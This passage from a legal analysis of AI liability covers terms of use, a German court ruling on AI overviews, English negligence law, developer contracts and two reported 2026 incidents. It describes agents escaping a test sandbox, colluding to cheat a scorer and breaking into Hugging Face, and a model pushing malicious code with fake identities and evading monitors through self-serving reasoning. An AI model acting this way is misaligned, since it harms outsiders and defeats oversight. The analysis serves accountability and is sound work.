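The defence based on the terms looks weak. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim outright only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it, and a company that forbids a use in writing has foreseen it. If the misuse was foreseeable, a jury may still reduce the damages for the user's share of the fault. Adam was also a minor, and California generally lets minors disown their contracts. The referrals to sources of help are a better argument for OpenAI, because they are evidence of what it did to protect him. His parents could reply that a system that detected the danger 100 times should have done more than repeat the advice.

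Terms of use help a developer even less against a claim by someone who never accepted them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a suit in which a woman known as Jane Doe alleges that ChatGPT fed a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says OpenAI called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up or restrict his account. Police later arrested him, and he faced four felony charges involving bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon.

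The user is an obvious wrongdoer, and a strict version of this view would let Doe sue only him. But even the law that shields gun makers from lawsuits allows a claim against a seller that supplies someone it should know is dangerous. If Doe's account is true, OpenAI knew more about this user than most gun shops know about a customer. A law shielding AI developers could include a similar exception and still protect them from liability for users nobody had warned them about.

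### When the user could have checked

Munich's regional court ruled against Google on 28 May 2026, in a judgment that made news in June (LG München I, 2026). Google's autocomplete had suggested the German word for "scam" to people searching for a publishing house. When people searched for the two together, Google's AI overview, a summary that appears with the search results, answered "yes" and accused the publisher of dishonest practices. It had confused the publisher with unconnected companies, and the first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

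Google argued that the overview visibly summarised other people's websites and that readers could follow the links. The court accepted that readers might be able to check, but held that someone who makes a false statement is normally still liable even if further research could disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to headlines, since many people read only the headline. The overview made sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so readers had no particular reason to look further. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its benefit if everyone had to check every link.

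They also considered who could have prevented the error. Only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms, and it could have compared the summary with the pages it was based on. If Google were not responsible, the publisher might have had nobody to sue, because none of the websites had made the accusation.

The court granted an injunction, which required no proof of fault, and awarded no damages. Google planned to appeal and, according to The Decoder (2026), kept saying that "people can dig deeper and verify". Not all German courts agree. Four days after the Munich judgment, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, partly because users understand such results as summaries of other websites, according to Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, sees the German cases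 converging on liability and cites decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm, but does not discuss the Berlin one. The Hamm case may go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which could settle some of the disagreement.

The Munich judgment weakens the argument that users should check AI output, but partly supports the one that deployers should pay. Google had both developed the AI and offered it to the public. But Vetrugno thinks the judgment's principle applies to any company that places a generative system between itself and the public. In the dosing example, that description would fit the software firm or the hospital at least as well as the developer.

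Checking doses is part of a nurse's job, so it would be reasonable to expect more of a nurse than of someone glancing at search results. This holds only if the hospital allowed enough time and the error was one a nurse could spot. The patient, like the publisher, did not use the AI and had no opportunity to check it.

### Harm that no user asked for

This view is hard to apply when there is no wrongdoer. Suppose an accounting firm tells an AI agent to match its invoices against a supplier's records. The agent finds the supplier's database locked, searches the firm's old emails for a password, logs in and damages the records. Nobody at the firm asked for a break-in or would have approved one.

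Supporters of this view can best reply that the firm still chose to give the agent access to its email and let it work unsupervised, and that it kept the savings. They could extend an employer's vicarious liability for its staff to companies that use agents. The supplier would then know whom to sue, and the firm could insure itself and buy its next agent from a developer with a better record. This view would also hold developers responsible when they run their own agents, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face.

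This is a good answer to the supplier's complaint, but it requires deployers to be liable without fault. If the supplier had to prove negligence, the firm could say that it had followed the developer's instructions and had no warning that the agent searched for passwords, even though the developer might have seen the same behaviour in its own tests. If the developer were also protected from liability, the supplier could have no claim against anyone, much like the gap that worried the Munich judges. A California law from 2025 bars both developers and deployers from defending themselves on the ground that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but it does not tell a court which of them should pay.

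Senate Bill 3444 would have widened this gap by protecting developers from liability for catastrophic crimes that a model commits with no meaningful human intervention. The usual justification for a shield is that someone else chose to do harm, but in these cases nobody did. People who hold this view could therefore limit the shield to harm that someone intended. The con man would then answer alone for his letter, but the agent's developer would have to defend itself under ordinary law.

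## The view that contracts and ordinary negligence law are enough

Supporters of this view want AI developers to have neither special duties nor special protection from liability. The developer, the software firm and the hospital would divide the risk by contract, and judges would decide what each owed the patient under the law that already applies to drug companies and crane operators.

Supporters of this view have a reasonable case for bargaining. A hospital whose pharmacists check every dose needs few guarantees from its AI supplier and may prefer a lower price. A clinic with no pharmacist may pay more for a supplier that promises a tested error rate and accepts liability for exceeding it. A single statutory rule would impose the same terms on both. Where the contract leaves a gap, or the injured person never signed one, a court can decide what reasonable care required on the facts, so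 nobody has to predict which harms will matter.

Relying on contracts and ordinary negligence law works only if the firms understand the risk and can refuse a bad deal. Courts must also be willing to hold a distant developer liable for carelessness.

### How English courts would probably decide

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which gave the example of an NHS trust that was responsible, as deployer, for a supplier's defect, broadly supports this view. It concluded in July 2026 that English law can largely deal with AI harm without a special liability regime, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Whittaker, who belonged to the expert group that advised on the new statement, points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* that courts have often cited the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and digital securities.

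The Taskforce expects contracts to settle most questions of liability between companies in the supply chain, through warranties (promises about quality), indemnities and limits on liability. *New tech, old law*, a commentary on the draft by the law firm Shoosmiths, advises companies to treat negligence claims against each other as a fallback.

Negligence law covers most of what contracts leave open, including the patient's claim. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that the maker of a narrow application may owe a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the output was likely to contain harmful errors that staff would struggle to detect. The software firm could be in that position. The developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for "unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses".

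The phrase "insufficiently tested" makes sense if it protects a developer whose customer skipped its own tests. But if it also covered uses that the developer itself had neglected to test, the developer could reduce its liability by testing less.

The Taskforce is less protective of developers when AI acts without supervision. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, it thinks "a developer and/or deployer" is "highly likely" to be liable for harm that a system causes autonomously, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. The phrase "and/or" leaves open which of them should pay. In the earlier example of the accounting firm's agent, perhaps only the developer could have foreseen the break-in. "Highly likely" also seems optimistic, because the Taskforce accepts that courts may struggle to hold providers liable for highly autonomous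 systems without developing the law further.

The Taskforce thinks a developer is unlikely to be liable for criminal misuse unless the AI was obviously dangerous, or the developer had the power to prevent the misuse and should have used it. The more general the model, the more extreme the case would have to be. The Taskforce compares the developer to a knife maker, who also knows that some customers are violent. A&O Shearman doubts the comparison, because misuse of a model could do far more damage. The comparison also ignores a developer's ability to refuse requests that come through an API, as does the comparison with gun makers.

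English judges have sometimes let claims proceed against companies far up a supply chain. *Begum v Maran* concerned a man who died while breaking up an old ship in Bangladesh. The Court of Appeal held in 2021 that a company involved in selling the ship for scrap arguably owed him a duty of care, because it knew how dangerous the yards there were.

A company may also be more likely to owe a duty if it has previously issued updates to deal with risks. This seems to penalise good behaviour, though A&O Shearman replies that a company that stopped issuing them would risk breaching any duty it already had, and would make an injury more likely. If courts applied this to frontier developers, it would affect those that keep updating a model behind an API more than those that publish a model's weights and then stop updating it.

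The patient would still have to prove what caused the wrong dose, though courts can draw inferences against a defendant that failed to keep records. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords considered workers who had each been exposed to asbestos by several employers. It let them recover damages without proving whose asbestos had made them ill, because each employer had materially increased the risk. The same approach might help a patient who cannot prove whether the developer's training or the software firm's fine-tuning caused the error, but judges have kept the exception narrow.

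Wiggin's *Advanced AI Assistants* reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, concluded that the law of England and Wales gives "insufficient protection" against the harms likely to come from advanced AI assistants. This conflicts less with the Taskforce's conclusion than it seems to, because the Taskforce set out to describe how existing law applies and made no proposals for reform.

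### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, makes a fuller argument for negligence in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (*Yale Journal on Regulation*, 2026). Most legal scholars of AI have preferred stricter rules, but many were thinking of single-purpose machines, such as self-driving cars. Ramakrishnan writes about foundation models, the general-purpose models underneath products like the dosing assistant.

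He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to break into a crypto wallet and steal the money. A general rule of strict liability would make the developer pay, even though nothing was wrong with the model. Most of the benefit from such a model goes to the public rather than its developer, so a developer that had to pay for every misuse might withhold abilities that do more good than harm. In a negligence case, a court can consider those wider benefits when deciding whether releasing the model was reasonable.

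This is a strong objection to strict liability for misuse. It is weaker against the Future of Life Institute's model bill and the AI LEAD Act, because both require a claimant who relies on product liability to show that the model was defective.

Ramakrishnan mainly objects that product liability covers too little. It generally depends on a commercial sale or distribution, so it may not apply when a developer runs a dangerous model internally, gives away the weights or lets thieves copy them. A general duty of care can cover all three cases. He also worries that product liability makes jurors focus on the finished product and its consumers instead of on whether the developer followed sound procedures and who else was at risk.

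He admits that negligence law has gaps. It seldom compensates people for purely financial loss or emotional distress. If a careless developer's AI sales agent defrauds a customer, possibly nobody is liable, because the agent is not a legal person and the developer had no duty to prevent that kind of loss. Ramakrishnan would widen the duty of care so that developers must take reasonable care not to release agents that do things the criminal law or the law of intentional wrongs would forbid a person to do. The supplier whose database the accounting firm's agent damaged could then sue the developer for its financial losses if the developer had been careless.

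Ramakrishnan's other reform, the "behavioral malfunction doctrine", would help claimants who cannot easily get evidence from a developer's files. If an AI system behaved badly enough, the question of the developer's carelessness could go to a jury without further evidence. One of his examples is a chatbot that encourages a child to commit suicide. The jury could still decide that the developer had been careful, and the claimant would still have to prove that the chatbot caused the harm. In a stronger version, the developer would have to prove that it had been careful.

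The patient in the dosing case does not need the wider duty, because negligence law already covers physical injury. The malfunction doctrine might also help, since a dose several times too high clearly falls short of what people can expect from a dosing assistant. It may not fall short of what they can expect from a general model whose developer has warned that it gets numbers wrong. The doctrine also would not establish whether the fault came from the developer's training or the software firm's fine-tuning.

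American courts would have to adopt both reforms state by state, and settlements give them fewer chances to do so. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide. By January 2026 Character.AI and Google had agreed to settle that case and four related ones.

Ramakrishnan agrees with this view about which rule courts should apply, but he does not think negligence law and contracts are enough, even with his reforms. A developer that looks for a danger and finds it creates evidence that future claimants can use, so the fear of lawsuits may discourage it from looking. He calls after-the-fact liability alone "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He wants government bodies or credible outside experts to make sure developers investigate risks before anyone gets hurt.

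### The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic set

The companies' standard contracts are a partial test of the Future of Life Institute's claim that developers routinely push liability onto their customers. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* cover businesses that use its API. OpenAI divides its terms among several documents, including a Services Agreement issued in May 2025 and its *Service terms* (2026), last updated on 13 November.

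| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 agreement, except where marked) |
|---|---|---|
| Claims the customer must cover | Those related to data that the customer or its users put in, or to use that breaks the usage policy or other restrictions | Those related to the customer's own applications or content, or to use that breaks the agreement |
| Claims the developer must cover | Intellectual property claims over authorised paid use and its outputs | Intellectual property claims over the service and, under the 2026 terms, over outputs |
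| Cap on other liability | The customer's fees for the previous 12 months | The customer's payments for the previous 12 months, with no cap for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Checking outputs | The customer must judge whether outputs suit its purpose and need human review, and must tell users to check facts | The customer is solely responsible for how it uses outputs and for evaluating their accuracy |
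| Modified models | No cover for claims that arise from the customer's modifications | No cover for claims that arise from anyone else's modifications or, under the 2026 terms, from fine-tuning files the customer had no right to use |

Both developers take on a cost of intellectual property claims that might otherwise fall on their customers. They presumably offered this because business customers feared copyright suits and could buy from a competitor, which is how supporters of bargaining expect a market to work. Neither company makes a similar promise about physical injury.

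OpenAI's 2025 agreement shifted the cost of injuries to its customers. The dosing assistant would count as a customer application, so the software firm would have had to cover OpenAI's liability to the patient, including legal fees, even if the firm had followed every rule. Suppose the firm spent $60,000 a year on the API, and the court put OpenAI's share of the $1 million loss at $200,000. The firm would have owed OpenAI the full $200,000, because the agreement's liability cap did not apply to indemnities. If the firm had sued OpenAI for supplying a faulty model, it could have recovered at most $60,000 unless OpenAI had been grossly negligent or worse.

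An older version of OpenAI's agreement, *Business terms*, had the same indemnity for customer applications. OpenAI has since revised the agreement, effective 1 January 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. Its summary, *OpenAI business terms*, lists a cap of twelve months' spending and an indemnity for intellectual property claims among the provisions in force in May 2026.

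Anthropic asks for a narrower indemnity, which a customer does not owe merely because a claim concerns the customer's product. Anthropic could argue that the patient's claim "related to" the weight and test results that the nurse typed in, but the software firm would reply that the claim was about the answer. The indemnity also does not apply to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of law, though it is debatable whether that includes ordinary negligence. Anthropic gets most of its protection from the cap and from supplying its service "as is".

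Both companies require customers to check outputs. OpenAI also states in its terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment. Yet it sells ChatGPT for Healthcare, under terms that forbid users to rely "primarily or solely" on its output when making decisions about a patient. A court might find it hard to treat clinical use as something customers chose to do without OpenAI's approval.

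OpenAI also makes users responsible for supervising its agents and for what the agents do on their behalf. The Taskforce thinks a developer's own liability becomes more likely in such cases, so the contract and the general law may assign responsibility differently. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI and the liability gap your contracts may not cover* (2026) warns that customers often bear the risk of agents' actions under agreements written for passive software.

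The modification clauses that apply to fine-tuned models deal only with intellectual property. OpenAI's older terms expressly excluded claims arising from a customer's fine-tuning, and the 2025 agreement used the broader word "modification". Neither company promises that its safety training will still work after a customer retrains the model. If fine-tuning made the model less likely to warn about unusual doses, the software firm would probably have no contractual claim against the developer.

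The Institute's claim is therefore largely right about physical injury and wrong about copyright, at least under these two companies' standard terms. A large customer may negotiate better terms.

### Why a stranger can sue but a customer may pay

The duty to take care towards the patient comes from the general law, so two companies cannot cancel it between themselves. They can still agree which of them will bear the cost.

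In *Thompson v T Lohan (Plant Hire) Ltd*, an English case from 1987, a company rented out an excavator with a driver, on terms that made the customer responsible for claims arising from the driver's work. The driver carelessly killed a man at the customer's quarry. The man's widow recovered damages from the rental company, which employed the driver, and the Court of Appeal made the customer reimburse the company. The contract did not reduce the widow's damages, but it made the customer pay for the carelessness of a driver it had neither trained nor employed. A software firm that indemnifies an AI developer against faults in how the developer trained its model is in much the same position.

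A contract can also affect a stranger's claim indirectly. If the software firm had promised to test the assistant on children's doses, the developer could argue that it reasonably relied on that promise. The argument would be much weaker if the developer had withheld its own worrying test results.

The hospital has no contract with the developer, so the developer's cap does not apply if the hospital seeks a contribution. The developer may then pass the cost to the software firm under an indemnity. The firm has fewer options, because England's contribution statute lets companies restrict or exclude contribution claims against each other by express agreement.

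Anthropic's terms also keep a party bound by its contractual obligations after it delegates them with permission, which is the principle behind non-delegable duties. But this rule protects only the other party to the contract, and those obligations do not include keeping patients safe.

### Customers with no bargaining power

A small software firm accepts Anthropic's terms by clicking or by using the service. Anthropic can change them on 30 days' notice. The firm can leave, but it may find similar terms elsewhere and would have to rebuild its product around another model and retest it.

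A&O Shearman describes companies in this position as the "squeezed middle". A hospital group may refuse to buy the dosing assistant unless the firm accepts full liability for injuries. If the firm then has to pay $1 million because of a fault in the model, and can recover only $60,000 from the developer, it bears the other $940,000. It could buy insurance if an insurer would cover a risk that neither the insurer nor the firm can inspect. The firm bears the loss because it had the least power in two negotiations, which has little to do with who could have prevented the injury.

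English law offers some help, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires disclaimers between businesses to pass a reasonableness test, in which courts can consider the parties' relative bargaining strength. EM Law (2026) advises that AI suppliers need highly specific wording to pass it. But in the excavator case the judges held that the Act's limits on excluding liability for negligence did not apply to the indemnity, because the widow's own claim was unaffected. A British customer of Anthropic also agrees to Irish law and to arbitration in Dublin, so it might not be able to use the Act.

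Arbitration is a further problem for this view, which relies on judges to develop the law. Both companies require arbitration for disputes with business customers, and arbitrators usually decide in private without setting precedents. Injured third parties can still go to court, but disputes over which company should finally pay will mostly stay out of court, so judges will have few chances to decide when a one-sided term goes too far.

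Supporters of this view could accept a limited rule against such terms and keep the rest of their position. For example, the law could let a developer enforce an indemnity against a small customer only when the customer had caused the loss by breaking the agreed conditions of use. Anthropic's terms already come fairly close to this. Larger companies could still negotiate freely.

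## Who could have prevented the harm in recent incidents

The four positions disagree partly about a factual question, namely who knows and controls enough to prevent a given harm. The dosing case is invented, but two incidents in July 2026 provide real evidence, because the organisations involved later published much of what they had known and when. In the first, OpenAI was testing its own models, with no outside deployer or user. In the second, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models from outside developers, and nearly all the trouble came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.

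### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

To measure how well its models could hack, OpenAI tested them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws. It disabled some safeguards so that the scores would reflect the models' full ability. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test ran in a sandbox separate from the internet and the company's other systems. The agents got out through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory, a JFrog program that OpenAI ran internally, and then broke into Hugging Face. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories.

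For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, studied about 1,300 transcripts. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, summarises the findings under the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on the test, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common reason in their written reasoning was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 per cent.

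OpenAI had at least two chances to stop the test earlier. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and other agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to agents using a board to move through the network. The staff on call decided the test could continue. In early July agents caused an outage by compromising Artifactory, which would have been a third warning if anyone had traced the cause in time. The attack that METR studied took place between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI has conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

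So one company had both the knowledge and the control, but the staff who let the test continue in June may not have known what the other team had seen in May. Making the company liable avoids the need to decide which of them should have acted, and it gives the company a reason to make sure such warnings reach people who can stop a test.

Only OpenAI could have changed the training. OpenAI's investigation found, according to Sabin, that during one training run agents increasingly learned to exploit their environment when the proper tools were missing or broken, and were sometimes rewarded for it. One agent exploited a flaw to reach the program it was supposed to recreate, copied the answer and was marked as successful. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says the company first saw the break-in mainly as a security problem and later concluded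 that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks.

Other companies had less control over what happened. JFrog could not repair a flaw it did not know about, though it may have been careless in creating it. Hugging Face could have fixed the weaknesses in its own servers, and some outside organisations could have secured login credentials they had left exposed in public. But probably none of them knew that OpenAI was running agents that had already got onto the internet.

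Most of the evidence about the missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Its agreement with METR excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from the investigation, and the investigators did not check the claims in OpenAI's report. OpenAI's account is believable, since a company has little reason to invent facts that would help people sue it, but it could be incomplete.

### California's suit

Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and California sued the company on 16 November 2026. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges in *People of the State of California v OpenAI Foundation* that OpenAI endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and that its public statements about safety were misleading. The suit follows several alleged cyberattacks, including the one on Hugging Face.

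These allegations concern OpenAI's own conduct, so the company cannot reply that a user broke its terms, as it did to Adam Raine's parents. OpenAI had already given its account of the Hugging Face incident in a technical report in August. It described the agents' actions as an unintended by-product of their attempts to solve the test, and said the guardrails it uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe.

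The first point is probably true, but companies need safeguards because agents do things that nobody intended, and California law already bars the defence that an AI acted autonomously. OpenAI can use the second point to argue that its customers' agents are less dangerous than the ones in the test. But the second point also suggests that OpenAI had a tool that could have caught the attack and was not using it on its least restricted models. A company has to stop a model from refusing in order to measure its hacking ability, but it can still monitor the model during the test.

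OpenAI's argument about hindsight is better. In June its staff knew that agents were moving through the network, but that is different from knowing they would attack another company. California could reply that a defendant has to foresee the kind of harm but not exactly how it happens, a principle that *Law at the Speed of AI* draws from negligence cases. If the kind of harm is agents entering systems without permission, OpenAI had seen milder examples in May and June.

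Hugging Face is not the plaintiff, so a judgment for the state would not necessarily compensate it.

### AISI's test of Mythos 5

AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 test runs with seven models, in which agents had to find a protected piece of data on a simulated network. It counts 19 actions outside the scope of the test, spread across ten runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who approves changes to the project, into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

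AISI deliberately left internet access on so the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It did not tell the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because it was not clear that models with alignment training needed such instructions. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task within the rules. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test live. A general security alert on 28 July revealed activity that had begun on 25 July, and staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

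The software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents attacked real targets under these conditions. AISI largely accepts the criticism. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and says it was too slow to revisit that judgment. AISI (2026) now says test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

However, the seven models behaved very differently with the same internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. The rate for Mythos 5 was about seven times the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol under the same tester, whereas the tenfold difference in the earlier example of two hospitals came from deployers' choices about the same model. The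 comparison between models is rough, because some prompts were incorrect and some agents reused accounts that earlier agents had left for them, so one bad run could lead to another.

### What would have stopped the attack

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed the worst run at AISI. An agent on a long task periodically summarizes its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, corrected wording that described real people as simulated, and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They let the model continue with simulated tools so it could not harm anyone.

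With all 16 additions, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 replays, counting preparations as well as completed steps. Yet after about four additions, it usually answered, when asked directly, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it continued in three of 25 replays.

These results suggest that AISI could have prevented most such attacks by explicitly prohibiting them, but not merely by making the facts clearer. The replays began with the attack already under way, so they tested whether the model would stop, not whether it would have started. A tester would normally put a prohibition in the original instructions, where it might work better. Still, a failure rate of three in 25 is far too high for a test on the open internet.

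Anthropic's model was the worst but not the only one with this problem. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues compared often continued attacking in situations where, when asked, they answered that this would hurt real people. For three of the six, answers and conduct largely matched when the researchers asked instead whether the maintainer was real. In a separate experiment with 100 simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32 per cent, Claude Opus 4.8 in 8 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7 per cent. The other four models did so in at most 1 per cent. Astra's figure is hard to interpret because in 89 per cent of its runs it correctly stated in its reasoning that the tool results were fabricated.

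The researchers suspect that training favoured models that reason their way to whatever conclusion lets them finish the task. For example, Mythos 5 often treated a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. All the invalid reasons the researchers recorded supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They could not confirm the cause because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model.

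The same lack of information makes it hard to judge whether Anthropic has fixed the problem. Its newer models attacked much less often, but they also recognised more often that they were in an alignment test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. AISI could not settle the question even with access to the models' full written reasoning, so an ordinary deployer has little chance of doing so.

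Anthropic also had evidence that it had not yet found. On 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its test, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth, from January, which staff noticed only in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, a search nobody outside the company could have run, and found nothing else as serious. If Anthropic had found the January incident promptly and told AISI, AISI would have had a good reason to reconsider leaving internet access on.

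Anthropic's monitoring might not have helped much. Järviniemi and colleagues report that the company's monitor would probably have missed the behaviour in one of its own incidents, which also involved Mythos 5, because the model's mistaken reasoning made its actions look legitimate. A deployer that relies on a similar monitor therefore depends on how the developer trained the model. AISI caught the attack through unusual network traffic instead.

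### How the four positions would assign responsibility

| Position | Attack on Hugging Face | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Core duties stay with the developer | OpenAI | Anthropic for its training and testing of the model, and AISI for how it ran its own test |
| Divide by control and fault | OpenAI, less a share for anyone else who was careless | Anthropic and AISI, in shares |
| Deployer or misuser answers | OpenAI, which was running the agents | AISI |
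| Contracts and ordinary negligence law | OpenAI, if it was careless and the law covers the loss | Whichever of them was careless, with their contract deciding who finally pays |

OpenAI is responsible for the first incident under all four positions because it was the developer, the tester and the operator. The incident is therefore little help in choosing between them, except on how to treat a supplier's carelessness. Suppose JFrog had been careless in writing the software that OpenAI relied on. If OpenAI had a non-delegable duty to keep its tests contained, JFrog's carelessness would count as OpenAI's breach, much as a mechanic's careless brake repair counts against the owner of a car. If responsibility were instead divided according to fault, Hugging Face might have to recover part of its loss from JFrog.

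Hugging Face may not have a legal claim even if people agree on who should answer for the harm. OpenAI had never released the model that did most of the damage, so product liability may not cover it. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) says the EU's reporting rules may also not cover a model that stays inside the company. A negligence claim could still fail for any purely financial loss. A core duty that began only when a developer released a model would not have covered the most serious incident of this kind that OpenAI has identified.

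In AISI's case, nobody seems to have suffered a loss that a court could compensate. Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code and a small business using the software had lost $100,000. If only deployers were liable, the business could claim against AISI but not against Anthropic. That rule seems too narrow, because AISI could not inspect or change the model's training, and the differences between models were large. The first two positions would both hold Anthropic responsible for any carelessness in training and testing the model. They differ mainly on whether the business could collect the full $100,000 from either party or only a share from each.

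A court would struggle to calculate those shares from control alone. AISI could have blocked the attack by restricting internet access, and Anthropic might have prevented it by training a model that did not attack strangers. If each could have prevented the whole loss, the court would have to choose between a 50–50 and an 80–20 split, for example, by comparing how careless each had been. AISI had admitted several mistakes, but the evidence against Anthropic would depend on training records, which the business would need a court order to see.

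Supporters of deployer liability have two good replies. First, AISI had asked to test the model without its filters, and a developer that had to pay for the harm might refuse such access in future, so outsiders would learn less about dangerous models. Second, AISI had the simpler remedy, because it could have restricted internet access without knowing anything about the training. But such restrictions can fail, so the model's behavior still matters. OpenAI had tried to isolate its agents from the internet, and they got out anyway.

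The doctrine of non-delegable duties would not make Anthropic liable for AISI's mistakes, because AISI was carrying out its own public function, not a job Anthropic had delegated to it. Anthropic's four earlier incidents fit the doctrine better. They happened in evaluations built by an outside partner, where a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet although they had been told they had no access. If the partner's carelessness caused the misconfiguration, a developer with a non-delegable duty to test safely would be liable to the owners of the systems its models entered. Under the ordinary rule on independent contractors, those owners might have to claim against the partner alone.

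## When changes by someone else end the developer's responsibility

In both July incidents, no one else had changed the models that misbehaved after their developers trained them. But in the dosing case, the software firm retrained the model on clinical notes and dosing tables before any nurse used it. If the assistant then fails to warn about an unusual dose, the developer can argue that its original model would have given the warning, and that the hospital was using a model the software firm had made.

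Five texts set different tests for when someone else's changes end the developer's responsibility. The Product Liability Directive and Colorado's act on automated decisions are law. The European Commission's guidelines on the AI Act are not binding, and the AI LEAD Act and the Future of Life Institute's model bill are proposals. The tests also have different effects, because making a software firm responsible for a model it has changed does not necessarily release the original developer.

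Suppose the developer trained a model with a trillion parameters on 10 trillion tokens, which are words or parts of words. On the usual estimate of six computing operations per parameter per token, that took 6×10^25 operations. The software firm fine-tunes the model on about 170 million tokens of clinical text, which takes about 10^21 operations, or one 60,000th as many.

### Counting computing operations

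Under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must document it. If the model is powerful enough to pose systemic risks, the provider must also test it, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not specify when a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the firm becomes one if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The usual sign of such a change is that the modification took more than a third as much computing as training the original model.

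In the example, the threshold is 2×10^25 operations, or 20,000 times what the software firm used. The firm would need more than 3 trillion tokens of clinical text to reach it. The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers "only in exceptional circumstances".

The threshold is lower if the firm does not know and cannot estimate how much computing the original training took. For a model with systemic risk, it is then a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3×10^24. A firm that used 5×10^24 operations on the model in the example would become a provider if the developer had kept its training figures secret, but not if it had published them. It seems wrong for a customer to take on more duties because the developer was secretive.

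Counting operations has the advantage that a firm can do it before modifying a model, without testing anything. The Commission also argues that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the systemic risk. But a firm that crosses the threshold only becomes an additional provider, and the original developer keeps its duties for the model it released. The guidelines also do not apply to liability law, so they would not decide the patient's claim.

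### Asking what the developer foresaw

Under the European Union's Product Liability Directive, a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold set in the relevant product safety rules. If those rules set no threshold, a modification is substantial under Article 4(18) only if it changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its initial risk assessment. The modification must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the existing one or increase the risk.

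It is unclear which definition of substantial modification covers fine-tuning. The law firm Freshfields expects difficulties because the AI Act defines the term for high-risk systems but not for general-purpose models. Hacker and Holweg propose in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that anyone who becomes a new provider under the AI Act should also become a new manufacturer under the Directive. A single definition would be simpler for firms, but if courts adopted the one-third threshold, almost no fine-tuning would count as substantial.

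The Directive's definition of a substantial change gives developers an incentive to assess risks less thoroughly. If a developer's risk assessment covers medical fine-tuning, the developer has foreseen that change and cannot call it substantial. A developer whose assessment covers less can more easily treat its customers' changes as substantial.

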